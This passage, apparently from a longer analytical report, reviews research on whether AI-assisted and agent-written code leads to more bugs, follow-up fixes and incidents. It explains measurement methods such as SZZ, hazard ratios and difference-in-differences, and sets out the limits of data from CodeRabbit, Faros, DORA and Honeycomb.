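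The company also has an interest in the result. It sorted the issues by its own scheme, and its article recommends its own product as part of the solution. This doesn't make the count wrong, but it is a reason to want a replication by someone with nothing to sell. The figure is fair evidence that reviewers of open-source projects in 2025 could expect more to correct in an AI-assisted pull request than in one written without AI. It is weak evidence that the same developer, building the same feature with AI, would produce 1.7 times as many defects, and it does not measure the defect rate of delivered software.

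### Controlled trials

An experiment can control for differences between developers and tasks by giving everyone the same task and randomly assigning who uses AI. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to this design, run in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants submitted 76 solutions for a new feature in a Java web application, about half of them written with AI. In the second phase, 75 other developers extended those solutions without AI, each randomly assigned code that had been written with or without it.

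The researchers found no sign that AI-assisted code is harder for the next person to work on. Developers who inherited it took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for those who inherited code written without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code quality didn't differ significantly either. The quality score came from CodeScene, the lead author's employer, and penalises complex and tangled code. The study had 75 participants instead of the planned 128, so the researchers could reliably detect only a large effect.

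The trial can't provide a defect rate, because Borg and colleagues excluded every solution that failed the acceptance tests. In the first phase, 20 people in the AI group and 23 in the other started but never submitted a valid solution. The numbers are similar, but they may combine faulty programs with abandoned ones. The researchers also assigned people in this phase partly by whether they liked working with AI, so a comparison of failures would not have been fully randomized. Most participants used autocompletion or chat, and none handed the whole task to an agent, as many developers now do.

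Earlier trials, which Borg and colleagues summarise, concentrated on speed. In GitHub's 2023 experiment with 95 freelance programmers, those with Copilot finished a small web server 55.8% faster. In a six-week trial at ANZ Bank with about 100 participants, work done with Copilot had fewer bugs and code smells, but the tasks were short algorithm exercises in Python, and not all the details of the method are public. Three field trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, with 4,867 developers, measured quality only crudely, by how often the code built successfully (could be assembled into a working program). The success rate fell at Accenture but did not differ when the researchers pooled all three companies.

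The excluded solutions in *Echoes of AI* would have been especially useful. The organisers had decided what the feature should do and written acceptance tests for it, so they were in a client's position. If they had recorded every participant's first submission and how it failed, they could have counted logic bugs and bugs of intent in both groups, whereas static analysis would have produced only the usual warnings.

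### Why a static analyser can't detect a bug of intent

A static analyser can use only the code and its rules. In the online shop's discount, the totals before and after tax are both numbers in the program, and comparing either with 100 is valid code, so an analyser would treat the right and wrong versions alike. A team could write a rule that forbids using the after-tax total in discounts, but only after learning from the owner which total was meant.

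An analyser also misses most logic bugs. It can catch an undefined constant or a call with too few inputs, because such code is inconsistent with itself or the rest of the program. The clinics' faulty way of finding the previous day has no such inconsistency; it just produces the wrong date. For the same reason, Improta and colleagues explicitly don't claim to measure whether the functions are correct. That would have required tests or some other source of right answers for nearly 800,000 functions. A tidy function that does something entirely different from what its docstring describes could count as free of defects.

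Occasionally a warning does point to a misunderstanding. Suppose the shop asks an AI model for a function that takes an order and the customer's country and returns the price with tax. If the model ignores the country and charges everyone the same tax, the analyser reports an unused input. It would report the same thing if the shop sold in only one country and the input were left over from an old plan. A person has to know how the shop charges tax to tell the serious error from the harmless leftover, and that information is in neither the code nor the analyser's rules.

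A reviewer who reads the description of a change can sometimes find bugs of intent as well. CodeRabbit includes "business logic mistakes" among its logic and correctness issues, and some of these may be bugs of intent. But the same category covers wrong dependencies, flawed control flow and faulty configuration, so we can't tell how much of the 75% increase comes from bugs of intent. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a synthesis of empirical studies, identifies misalignment between what people intend and what AI produces as a new kind of risk, and notes that researchers have no standard way of assessing the quality of AI-generated code. Judged by warning counts alone, two suppliers could look equally good even if one misunderstood its clients far more often.

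## Does AI code need more fixes after it has been merged?

Researchers disagree about whether AI code needs more fixes after it has been merged. Two teams counted later bug fixes in public projects and found about one and a half times as many for coding agents' code as for human code. Two other teams started from the fixes and looked for the changes that had caused the bugs. One found agents' changes slightly less often than expected, and the other found them much less often. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which fixes each team could see and how it linked them to earlier changes.

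### Fixes within 30 days

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, searched for follow-up fixes in popular GitHub projects. Their pull requests came from AIDev, a public dataset that records which agent opened each one. For every merged pull request, they looked for a later one that was labelled a fix in the dataset, merged into the same project within 30 days, and changed at least one of the same files. They excluded matches where the only shared files were routine ones, such as changelogs, which nearly every pull request changes.

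Unrelated changes can easily meet these conditions. Suppose the clinics' supplier merges the reminder feature on Monday, and on Thursday a colleague corrects an old spelling mistake elsewhere in the same file. Thursday's pull request is a candidate fix for Monday's, even though Monday's code didn't cause the mistake.

To weed out such coincidences, two of the researchers read the descriptions and code changes of 50 pairs. They agreed on 45 of them about whether the later change repaired something the earlier one had introduced. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged about 4,700 more pairs. In a fresh sample, one of the researchers agreed with 54 of the 60 fixes the model had identified, 27 out of 30 each for agents and humans. Neither the researchers nor the model separated logic bugs from bugs of intent.

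Of the agents' merges, 20.9% had a candidate fix, but only 3.68% (74 of 2,012) had a verified one. For human merges, the figures were 14.7% and 2.34% (95 of 4,063). In both groups, about one in six merges with a candidate fix had a verified one.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues express the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of a fix are the number of times one happened divided by the number of times it didn't, which is 74 ÷ 1,938 = 0.038 for agents and 95 ÷ 3,968 = 0.024 for humans. Dividing the agents' odds by the humans' gives an odds ratio of about 1.59. Because fixes are this rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the two percentages.

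This simple ratio would mislead if agents worked mostly in projects where everything needs more fixing. Suppose that 10% of merges in a hasty project need a fix and 1% in a careful one, whoever wrote them. If agents make 900 merges in the hasty project and 100 in the careful one, and humans do the reverse, 91 of the agents' 1,000 merges will need a fix and only 19 of the humans'. The researchers therefore compared agents and humans inside each project and combined the results:

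odds ratio = sum of (a × d ÷ n) ÷ sum of (b × c ÷ n)

For each project, a and b are the numbers of agents' merges with and without a fix, c and d are the same counts for humans, and n is the total. The formula gives exactly 1 for the hasty and careful projects. For the 218 real projects with merges from both groups, it gives 1.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39. The data are therefore consistent with agents' merges having anywhere from slightly higher odds of a fix than humans' merges to more than double the odds.

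The result provides little evidence about Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. The researchers cut the data off at the end of June 2025 so that both groups covered the same period. That left four merges by Cursor and no verified fix for GitHub Copilot, and the sample had few merges by Claude Code. Nearly all of the 74 agent merges with a fix must therefore have come from Codex and Devin.

More seriously, the researchers looked for fixes only among the pull requests in AIDev. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports that the dataset has 932,791 pull requests by agents but only 6,618 by humans, from 818 projects. That is about eight human pull requests per project over half a year. For *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) collected more than 400 non-agent pull requests per project from 489 Python projects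 over about a year. The search therefore probably missed most fixes by humans.

This gap wouldn't affect both groups equally. The same agent opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' merged code, while humans opened 89.1% of the verified fixes to human merged code. A search that misses most human fixes will therefore miss most repairs of human code but far fewer repairs of agents' code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because they applied the same conditions to both groups. But those conditions can't correct for a pool of possible fixes that is missing more repairs of human code, and the missing repairs might account for some or even all of the difference.

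### Tracing a fix back to its cause

The other common approach starts from the fixes. It uses a method called SZZ, after the initials of its three inventors, which has four steps:

1. Find the fixes, usually by searching the descriptions of commits for words such as "fix", "bug" or "crash".
2. Compare each file before and after the fix, and list the lines that the fix deleted or changed.
3. For each of these lines, look up the last earlier commit that changed it. Git, the usual system for storing a program's history, has a command for this called "blame".
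4. Mark that earlier commit as the one that introduced the bug.

Suppose a developer writes the clinics' faulty date calculation in March and a colleague corrects it in June. The blame command dates the line to March, so SZZ correctly marks the March commit. But if somebody renames a variable on that line in April, SZZ marks the harmless April commit instead. If the fix only adds something, such as the missing time limit on calls to the text-message company, there is no old line to look up. And if the June commit also tidies some neighbouring code, SZZ may also mark the commit that introduced that code.

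*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites earlier research in which about a fifth of the lines removed in bug fixes were removed only to restructure code. It also cites a study in which 36% of the commits identified as bug fixes by keywords were something else. SZZ, which traces bugs back from their fixes, also can't identify the cause of a bug that nobody has fixed.

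Testing SZZ's accuracy requires knowing which commit introduced each bug. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) used bug fixes whose developers had named that commit themselves. The version of SZZ in PyDriller, a popular research tool, had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67, meaning that 39% of the commits it marked had introduced a bug, and it found 67% of the commits that had. In *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), a test on the Linux kernel, several versions of SZZ averaged a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.52.

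Mazloomzadeh and colleagues applied PyDriller's version of SZZ to 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and 2,275 by humans, matched by project and period. They divided each project's period of agent use into four quarters. In every quarter, SZZ marked a commit as introducing a bug in a slightly smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of the humans'. The difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter, and it was very small even then.

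SZZ makes so many errors that it could miss a substantial difference. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 human changes introduce a bug, compared with 160 of every 1,000 agent changes. At a recall of 0.67, SZZ finds 67 and 107 of them. At a precision of 0.39, it also wrongly marks about 105 human changes. If it wrongly marks as many agent changes, the totals are 172 and 212, and the measured ratio is 1.23 instead of the true 1.6. A sample of this size, split into four quarters, could easily be too small to confirm that difference. But random errors wouldn't make the worse group look better, so they don't explain why agents did slightly better.

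In their census of repositories, Khosravani and Mockus also roughly measured how often AI commits introduce bugs. For each bug fix by a human, they checked whether an AI had made the previous commit to the same file. They then divided the AI's share of these earlier commits by its share of all commits in the project. For example, if an agent made 10% of a project's commits and 3.3% of those just before a human bug fix, the ratio would be 0.33. The ratio was 0.33 for Claude Code, and 0.38 and 0.56 for the open-source tools OpenHands and Aider.

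These ratios leave out every bug that an agent fixed, which could account for most or all of the agents' apparent advantage over humans. Suppose agents and humans introduce bugs equally often, agents fix half of their own bugs, and humans fix all the rest. Human fixes will then trace back to AI commits only about half as often as the agents' share of the work would predict, which gives a ratio of about 0.5. If agents fix two thirds of their own bugs, the ratio falls to about a third, the figure for Claude Code. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) found that agents made nearly half of the bug fixes to agents' code in 182 public projects.

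Khosravani and Mockus checked the shortcut against line-by-line blame on 357 examples, and the two methods agreed in 99% of cases about whether an AI or a human was responsible. The shortcut attributed only 2.0% of the examples to AI and blame only 1.1%, so agreement would have been high even if the two methods had picked different examples as AI. Recent history was also incomplete. Between 15% and 46% of later commits were missing, so the previous commit on record often wasn't the real one. Khosravani and Mockus call these ratios their weakest evidence on quality.

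They also counted how often developers reverted commits, which means withdrawing them entirely. Developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones in the same projects. For Aider, the figures were 0.17% and 0.90%. Developers reverted OpenHands' commits more often than human ones, at 1.38% against 1.03%.

### How long merged lines last

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues tracked whether 648,959 merged lines from 2,794 pull requests in AIDev were later changed or deleted, rather than looking for bugs. They checked every later commit in each project's main history, so the dataset's shortage of human pull requests didn't cause them to miss changes. By the end of 2025, developers or agents had changed 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human ones.

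The researchers summarise such differences with a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which still-unchanged lines in two groups are being changed at any given time. Within the same project, the ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93), so agents' lines changed at about a 17% lower rate. This result weights every pull request equally. When every line is weighted equally instead, a few very large pull requests dominate, and the ratio becomes 0.91 with an interval from 0.69 to 1.20, which is compatible with no difference.

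A changed line was not necessarily defective. If the clinics ask for reminders at 8 a.m. instead of 9, the line with the old time is replaced even though it worked. A defective line can also last for years because nobody uses that part of the program. Rahman and colleagues therefore sorted the later commits by their descriptions. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code and 32.5% of those that changed human code, a difference too small to conclude much from.

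Xia and Miller used newer data, from May 2025 to May 2026, and found a clearer difference in bug fixes. Within 180 days of the merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. The hazard ratio for changes made by bug-fixing commits was 1.51 (interval 1.06 to 2.16). When all changes were counted, agents' lines changed at about the same rate as human lines, with a hazard ratio of 1.11 (0.85 to 1.45).

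Xia and Miller's result is better evidence of a higher fix rate than the odds ratio of 1.62, because they searched whole project histories and could see fixes by both humans and agents. Humans made more than half of the bug fixes to agents' code in their data, but opened only 27.4% of those in the AIDev sample. The two studies counted different things, but we would expect this difference if AIDev lacks many human fixes.

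The weak point is how commits were identified as bug fixes. Xia and Miller used rules about a commit's description and the files it changed, with an AI model for unclear cases. Agents may label their fixes more consistently than people do. In Rahman and colleagues' data, 10.6% of the commits that changed agents' code could not be classified, compared with 15.9% of those that changed people's code. Agents made many of the fixes to their own code, so clearer labels could make those fixes easier to count. Xia and Miller's method agreed well with one researcher's labels on 100 commits. But when Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the result for bug fixes depended on how they classified the commits.

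They also reran their own analysis in 88 ways, 22 of which compared Devin's code with human code across all projects. When they treated each line as independent, Devin's lines changed significantly sooner in 15 of the 22. That treatment exaggerates the evidence, because one commit can rewrite hundreds of lines. When they allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 still showed a significant difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

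The same agent can look good when reverts are counted and bad when fixes are counted. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that projects reverted 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, about half the human rate. But in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' wider sample, 5.5% of Codex's merges had a verified fix, the highest share of any agent. Both findings can be true because maintainers may repair a small fault in a useful change rather than revert it.

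| Researchers | What they counted | AI relative to human (1 = equal) |
|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Merges with a verified fix within 30 days | 1.62 |
| Xia and Miller | Lines changed by a later bug fix | 1.51 |
| Xia and Miller | Lines changed for any reason | 1.11, not significant |
| Rahman and colleagues | Lines changed for any reason, pull requests weighted equally | 0.83 |
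| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Pull requests that SZZ linked to a later bug | Slightly below 1, mostly not significant |
| Khosravani and Mockus | AI commits just before a human bug fix, compared with the AI's share of all commits | 0.33 to 0.56 |

### Other possible explanations

Agents may get easier work. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers used them mainly for documentation, tests and managing dependencies (the outside code a program relies on). They matched pull requests by project and period but not by task, so easier work could explain why agents looked slightly better. Harder jobs seem to lead to more fixes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents' pull requests within the same project, adjusting for the number of files, and found that one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix.

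When Rahman and colleagues compared only tasks of the same type, such as fixes with fixes and features with features, their hazard ratio changed only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.87. But a label such as "feature" covers both a new button and a new payment system, and none of these studies measured difficulty directly.

The size of the changes explains little of the conflict. In Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' matched sample, agents and humans changed about the same number of lines. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that commits involving AI were smaller than human ones but needed more follow-up changes. The odds ratio of 1.62 isn't adjusted for size, so size may still have contributed to it. Devin's pull requests tended to be larger than human ones. Xia and Miller's figures are rates per line, so larger changes wouldn't raise them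 in the same way.

How carefully people review the code before the merge probably matters more. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. A fault that a reviewer would have caught in human code may therefore need fixing after the merge in AI code, even if the first drafts were equally good. Xia and Miller found some support for this. Agents' lines changed about 6% faster, relative to human lines, for every additional ten percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. This is a correlation, and projects that review less may differ in other ways too. It also covers all changes, not only fixes.

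People may also look harder for faults in code they know an AI wrote. And when an agent can prepare a fix in minutes, a developer may ask it to fix minor faults that would otherwise have been left alone. Either would raise the number of fixes even if the code had no more defects, but these studies can't show how often this happens.

The time allowed for finding faults affects the totals more than it affects the comparison. Half of the verified fixes within 30 days came in the first week, and agents had more fixes from the first day. In a business, many of these repairs would be finished before the client received the software. A 30-day search would miss a fault in the clinics' annual report, which nobody runs until December. Rahman and colleagues found no difference in how quickly lines changed during the first 14 days, but after 90 days the agents' lines changed more slowly.

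Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that the share of agents' pull requests with a marked commit fell between the second and third quarters of agent use. They suggest that better models and more experienced developers may be responsible. But people had also had less time to find and fix bugs in the later pull requests, which makes it harder to tell whether agents are improving.

### AI code in the human group

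All these comparisons assume that humans wrote the code in the human group. But in the census by Khosravani and Mockus, a search for Claude Code's account found only about one in 30 of its commits. At that rate, if a project has 2,000 hand-written commits and 1,000 by Claude Code, a researcher who relies on the account alone will identify about 33 of the AI commits and count the other 967 as human, so about a third of the commits in the human group will be AI-written.

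Such mixing pulls the measured ratio towards 1. If AI code really needs k times as many fixes as human code, and a share c of the supposedly human code is also AI code, then:

measured ratio = k ÷ (1 − c + c × k)

If AI code needs twice as many fixes as human code, the measured ratio is 2 when the human group contains no AI code, 1.6 when a quarter of it is AI code, 1.33 when half is, and 1.05 when nine-tenths is. This assumes that hidden AI code needs about as many fixes as labelled AI code. Hidden AI code also shrinks the measured difference if AI code needs fewer fixes. It can therefore explain a ratio close to 1, but not why some results are above 1 and others below.

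It is hard to tell from the datasets how much mixing there is. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found signs of an agent in under 1% of the commits in their human group. But fewer than 2% of Codex's commits carry any marker, so a missing marker is weak evidence that no agent was involved, and autocompletion usually leaves no trace.

As developers write less code by hand, even perfect detection of AI code won't give researchers a good comparison group. The remaining handwritten code may be work that developers consider too delicate for AI, or work by developers who refuse to use it. A difference in fix rates between AI and handwritten code could then come from differences in the tasks or the developers.

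Different amounts of AI code can still be compared without a purely human project. Xia and Miller followed projects month by month. When agents' share of a project's code was ten percentage points higher at the end of one month, the odds that a commit in the next month was a repair were about 8% higher. The increase was nearly the same for commits by humans alone. However, agents might have spread fastest in projects that were growing quickly and would have needed more repairs anyway.

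Researchers can also compare agents with one another, or code that people reviewed with code that nobody reviewed. *Between the Commits* (2026) examines a program written entirely by AI, so it has no human-written code to compare against. It traces each block of code to the commit that produced it and the event that prompted the work. This can help explain how faults arise, but it can't show whether a human would have introduced fewer.

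### Which models wrote the code?

Most of the merged code in these studies dates from 2025. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared merges from the first half of that year. Rahman and colleagues used pull requests up to August, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used them up to November, and Khosravani and Mockus ran their bug analysis on an October snapshot. Claude Code launched in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Codex in May with codex-1. Only Xia and Miller's data extend into 2026, ending in May. Claude Opus 4.8, the model that judged the follow-up fixes, is newer than the code it judged.

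The figures of 3.68% and 2.34% therefore describe 2025 and are a poor estimate for a supplier using agents in late 2026. The studies also show no clear trend to extrapolate. Rahman and colleagues' hazard ratio fell to 0.70 for pull requests merged after mid-May 2025, an apparent improvement, but the ratio was 0.96, with a wide interval, when they compared Copilot, Codex and the other supervised agents with humans in the same project and month. The AI code that Xia and Miller studied is newer still, and it needed more bug fixes than human code.

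## What happens to defects and outages when a whole organisation adopts AI coding tools?

Firms that adopt AI coding tools often report more bugs and outages in total, partly because they deliver more changes. It is less clear whether each change becomes riskier, and much of the evidence comes from companies that sell products for managing the problem. Comparing how often AI and human changes need follow-up fixes can't answer this question, because adoption also affects how much code an organisation produces, who writes it and how carefully colleagues review it, which may make the code people still write by hand better or worse.

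### Comparing adopters with non-adopters

If a supplier counts its defects before and after adopting AI, the difference will also reflect everything else that changed in the meantime, such as a demanding new client or a more thorough tester. Researchers therefore use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same period. Here is an invented example:

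| Defects per thousand lines | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 4.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| Non-adopters | 3.0 | 3.6 | +0.6 |

estimated effect = (5.0 − 4.0) − (3.6 − 3.0) = 0.4

The method subtracts the gap that existed between the two groups before anyone adopted AI, and the increase that the non-adopters had too, perhaps because everyone's testing tools improved. AI would appear to have added 1.4 defects per thousand lines if we only compared the two groups afterwards, and 1.0 if we looked only at the adopters.

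The estimate of 0.4 is correct only if the adopters' rate would also have risen by 0.6 without AI. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so researchers check whether the two groups' rates moved together in the months before adoption. If they did, the assumption is more plausible but still not proven. For example, a firm might adopt AI in the same month that it starts a rushed rebuild of its main product, and the estimate would then include the rebuild's bugs in the effect of AI.

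### A car maker's defect records

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise and Peril of AI-Assisted Programming*, applied this method to the internal development logs of a large Chinese car manufacturer that had adopted an assistant similar to GitHub Copilot. Their evidence is unusually direct because they counted defects the company had recorded rather than an analyser's warnings. They found no statistically significant reduction in defect density, but the defects were more severe.

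The overall result combines two ways of using the assistant, and defect density differed between them. It was higher in functions for which developers had used chat and lower where they had used code completion. Defects were more severe in both cases. Developers may turn to chat when they are stuck and accept completions for routine lines, so the difficulty of the work might explain some of the difference.

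Average severity can rise without an increase in the number of severe defects. If a program has ten defects, two of them severe, and code completion prevents five of the minor ones, the share that are severe rises from 20% to 40%, although there are still only two. This could explain the result for code completion, but not the result for chat, where both the number of defects per line and their average severity were higher.

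### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

For open-source projects, researchers have mostly had to rely on warnings. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) covers 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. The researchers dated each adoption by the first Cursor configuration file in the project's history, and compared these projects with 1,380 similar ones that had no such file.

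The study built a model using only data from months when projects weren't using Cursor. The model predicts a project's figures from their usual level, the general trend in that month, and details such as the project's size and number of contributors. The study then compared the predictions for each adopter with what happened. The intervals below are calculated from the study's reported standard errors.

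| Outcome | Change after adoption | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +3% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines added per month | +29% | +4% to +58% |
| Static analysis warnings in the project | +30% | +18% to +44% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% | −2% to +17% |
| Code complexity | +42% | +27% to +57% |

In the first month, the projects added three to five times as many lines as expected, but this surge ended after two months. The extra warnings and complexity remained. Growth alone shouldn't explain them, because the model adjusts for the size of each project. Complexity here is a score for how hard the code is to follow, and hard-to-follow code may well lead to defects later, but neither the warnings nor the complexity score is a count of defects. The projects in the comparison group may have used other AI tools, so the estimates are for adding Cursor to whatever a project already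 used.

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared open-source projects with and without written instructions for the AI, such as a file of coding rules, saved alongside their code. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, code complexity rose by 53% in those without instructions and by 27% in those with them. Warnings rose 1.7 times as much in the projects without instructions. Both groups produced about a third more commits.

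The researchers present this as a hypothesis to test, because disciplined teams may be more likely both to write such files and to keep their code simple. In the Cursor study, every adopter had a configuration file, because He and colleagues used those files to identify adopters, and complexity still rose by 42%. The studies cover different tools and periods, but the Cursor result shows that a configuration file doesn't guarantee a small increase.

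### Who writes the code after adoption

AI can also change the mix of contributors. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) examined Microsoft's open-source projects after GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. They couldn't see who used Copilot, so they compared projects in programming languages that the preview officially supported with projects in other languages.

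Occasional contributors became much more active, and those who had previously contributed least made 43.5% more commits. The most experienced contributors made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more code. Pull requests needed 2.4% more revision before the projects accepted them.

That small increase in rework could arise even if nobody's code got worse. If newcomers' changes need more correction than experts' changes and newcomers now submit a larger share, the average goes up. Whether the AI or the new mix of contributors caused a defect makes no difference to a client, but it matters to a supplier because the remedies differ. The rework in this study also took place before merging, so it measures the corrections reviewers asked for, not the defects they missed. And the 2021 preview of Copilot completed lines and functions, which is very different from what agents do now.

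### The defect rate and the number of defects

The total number of defects depends on both the defect rate and the amount of work delivered:

defects delivered = defects per change × changes delivered

A team that delivers 500 changes a month with 4 defects per hundred changes delivers 20 defects a month. If it doubles its output and the rate stays the same, it delivers 40. If it doubles its output and AI lowers the rate to 3 per hundred, it delivers 30, so the support desk has 50% more defects to deal with even though each change has fewer on average. The rate would have to halve to keep the total at 20.

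Who receives those defects depends on what the team does with its extra capacity. If it builds twice as much for the same client at the same defect rate, that client gets twice as many defects. If it takes on twice as many clients instead, the supplier's total still doubles, but each client gets as many as before.

Figures from Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, nearly fit a constant rate of incidents per merged change. Its *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports about 18.5 incidents per quarter in 2024, before most of the company's engineers used AI. Honeycomb had 32 incidents in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second, while it merged about 2.5 times as many changes as before. By June 2026, AI had helped write at least 82.6% of new lines of code.

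| | Incidents relative to 2024 | Incidents per merged change relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.7 times | 0.7 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.9 times | 1.15 times |
| Both quarters together | 2.3 times | 0.9 times |

After the first quarter, AI seemed to have cut incidents per change by about 30%, but the next quarter reversed that. Quarterly counts this small vary a lot by chance. The figure of 2.5 for output growth is also approximate. If output only doubled, incidents per change over the half-year were about 15% higher than in 2024 instead of slightly lower. Honeycomb also hired engineers and shifted towards new products in the same period, and it had no comparison group. Its figures are good evidence that total incidents rose, but weak evidence about whether incidents per change did.

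Spotify, like Honeycomb, is producing far more changes. It responded by reviewing its testing, monitoring and ability to roll back faulty releases, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

### Failed deployments

Many firms track two rates defined by DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud. Both concern deployments, the occasions on which a team puts new code into live use. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) defines them as follows:

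- The change failure rate is the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, usually a rollback to the previous version or an urgent fix.
- The rework rate is the share of deployments that nobody planned and that the team made because of an incident in live use.

If the clinics' supplier makes 50 deployments in a month and has to roll back two of them immediately, its change failure rate is 4%. If three of the 50 were unplanned repairs after incidents, its rework rate is 6%. The missing reminders for appointments on the 1st wouldn't count towards the change failure rate, because the deployment seemed to go well. They would count towards the rework rate if the supplier made an unplanned deployment to fix them, but towards neither rate if it included the fix in its next planned release. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) explains that DORA added the rework rate in 2024 because the change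 failure rate didn't rise and fall with DORA's other measures.

Both rates depend on how many changes go into each deployment. If each change has probability p of breaking the deployment, and a deployment contains m independent changes, then:

change failure rate = 1 − (1 − p)^m

If each change has a 1% risk of causing a failure, the change failure rate is 4.9% for deployments of five changes, 5.9% for six and 9.6% for ten. A team whose deployments grow because AI-assisted changes accumulate between releases will therefore have a higher change failure rate, even if each change is no riskier than before.

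In June and July 2025, DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals about their work, their use of AI and how well their teams' deployments went. Those who had adopted AI more fully reported less stable software delivery, but also faster delivery and better code. In DORA's 2024 survey, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% increase in instability. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) suggests that a larger volume of changes causes instability where testing and other controls are weak.

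DORA's results are respondents' judgements of their own teams, not counts from deployment records. Its adoption score combines how much respondents relied on AI, how often they turned to it and how much they trusted its output. People who trust AI's output are likely to think well of the code it helps to write, so including trust in the score may partly explain the link between adoption and better code. Trust is a less likely explanation for the link with instability, since it would hardly incline people to report more failures. But the survey was taken at a single point in time, so the instability may have come first, with struggling teams turning to AI for help.

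In May 2026, DORA published a further report on the return on investment from AI. The blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) describes a financial model in that report where the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after adoption. Both rates are modelled figures, not measurements. Under this model, a team that also doubled its deployments would have 2.4 times as many failed ones, mostly because of the doubling. The post also cites increases of 242% in incidents per pull request and nearly 60% in monthly incidents. These match the figures from the company Faros, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

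### The Faros figures

Faros sells software that tracks the work of engineering teams, so it has records from many companies. Its report *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) analysed two years of data on 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. The report compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Bugs per developer were 54% higher in the quarters of high use, and incidents per pull request were 242.7% higher.

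Faros had no comparison group of non-adopters, so these figures include the effects of anything else that changed as AI use grew. Faros also reported only measures that correlated statistically significantly with AI use. This left out measures that stayed about the same, which makes adoption look more disruptive than it may have been.

The incident figures are hard to reconcile. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, and Faros found that developers merged 16.2% more pull requests. If the number of developers stayed constant, incidents per pull request would have risen by about 36% (1.579 ÷ 1.162 = 1.36), but the reported rise is 242.7%. For a rise that large, the number of pull requests would have had to fall by more than half (1.579 ÷ 3.427 = 0.46).

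Averaging percentages across teams could produce such a mismatch. If one team goes from 1 incident to 5 and another stays at 50, the average increase is 200%, but the total rises only from 51 to 55. Faros may also have had data from different teams for each measure. Whatever the reason, the 242.7% figure is a poor guide to how many more incidents a typical firm should expect.

The bug figures fit together better, but what they imply depends on the denominator. Pull requests were 51.3% larger in the periods of high AI use, and each developer completed 66.2% more "epics", which are large features that take several weeks. Dividing Faros's averages by one another gives rough estimates:

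| Bugs counted per | Change with high AI use |
|---|---|
| Developer | +54% |
| Pull request | +29% |
| Large feature | about −7% |
| Line changed | about −15% |

The last two rows are only approximate, because the averages may cover different teams and epics may have become smaller. Still, they suggest that much of the increase in bugs came from doing more work. Faros says it has not yet checked whether the increase in bugs and incidents persists after adjusting for pull request size.

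Faros published newer results in August, based on the latest 12 months of data. Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026) compares them with the earlier ones:

| Increase in | Earlier data | Newer data |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per pull request | 242.7% | 14.5% |
| Incidents per month | 57.9% | 125.4% |
| Bugs per pull request | 28.7% | 43.9% |
| Average size of pull requests | 51.3% | 71.8% |
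| Pull requests merged without review | 31.3% | 76.3% |

The newer incident figures are at least consistent with each other. They fit a company that merges about twice as many pull requests (2.254 ÷ 1.145 = 1.97) and in which each one is slightly more likely to lead to an incident. Incidents per pull request rose by 14.5%, compared with 242.7% in the earlier figures. Faros takes this as a sign that the quality of individual changes has stabilised, but the rise may also be smaller because teams already used a lot of AI at the start of the newer period, which left less change to measure. Bugs per pull request rose more than before, though again by less than pull request size did.

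Faros argues that the problems come from how AI writes code, not from how people review it. Its data can't establish this, because many more changes also skipped review. Faros recommends giving AI tools better context and guardrails, which it offers to help with.

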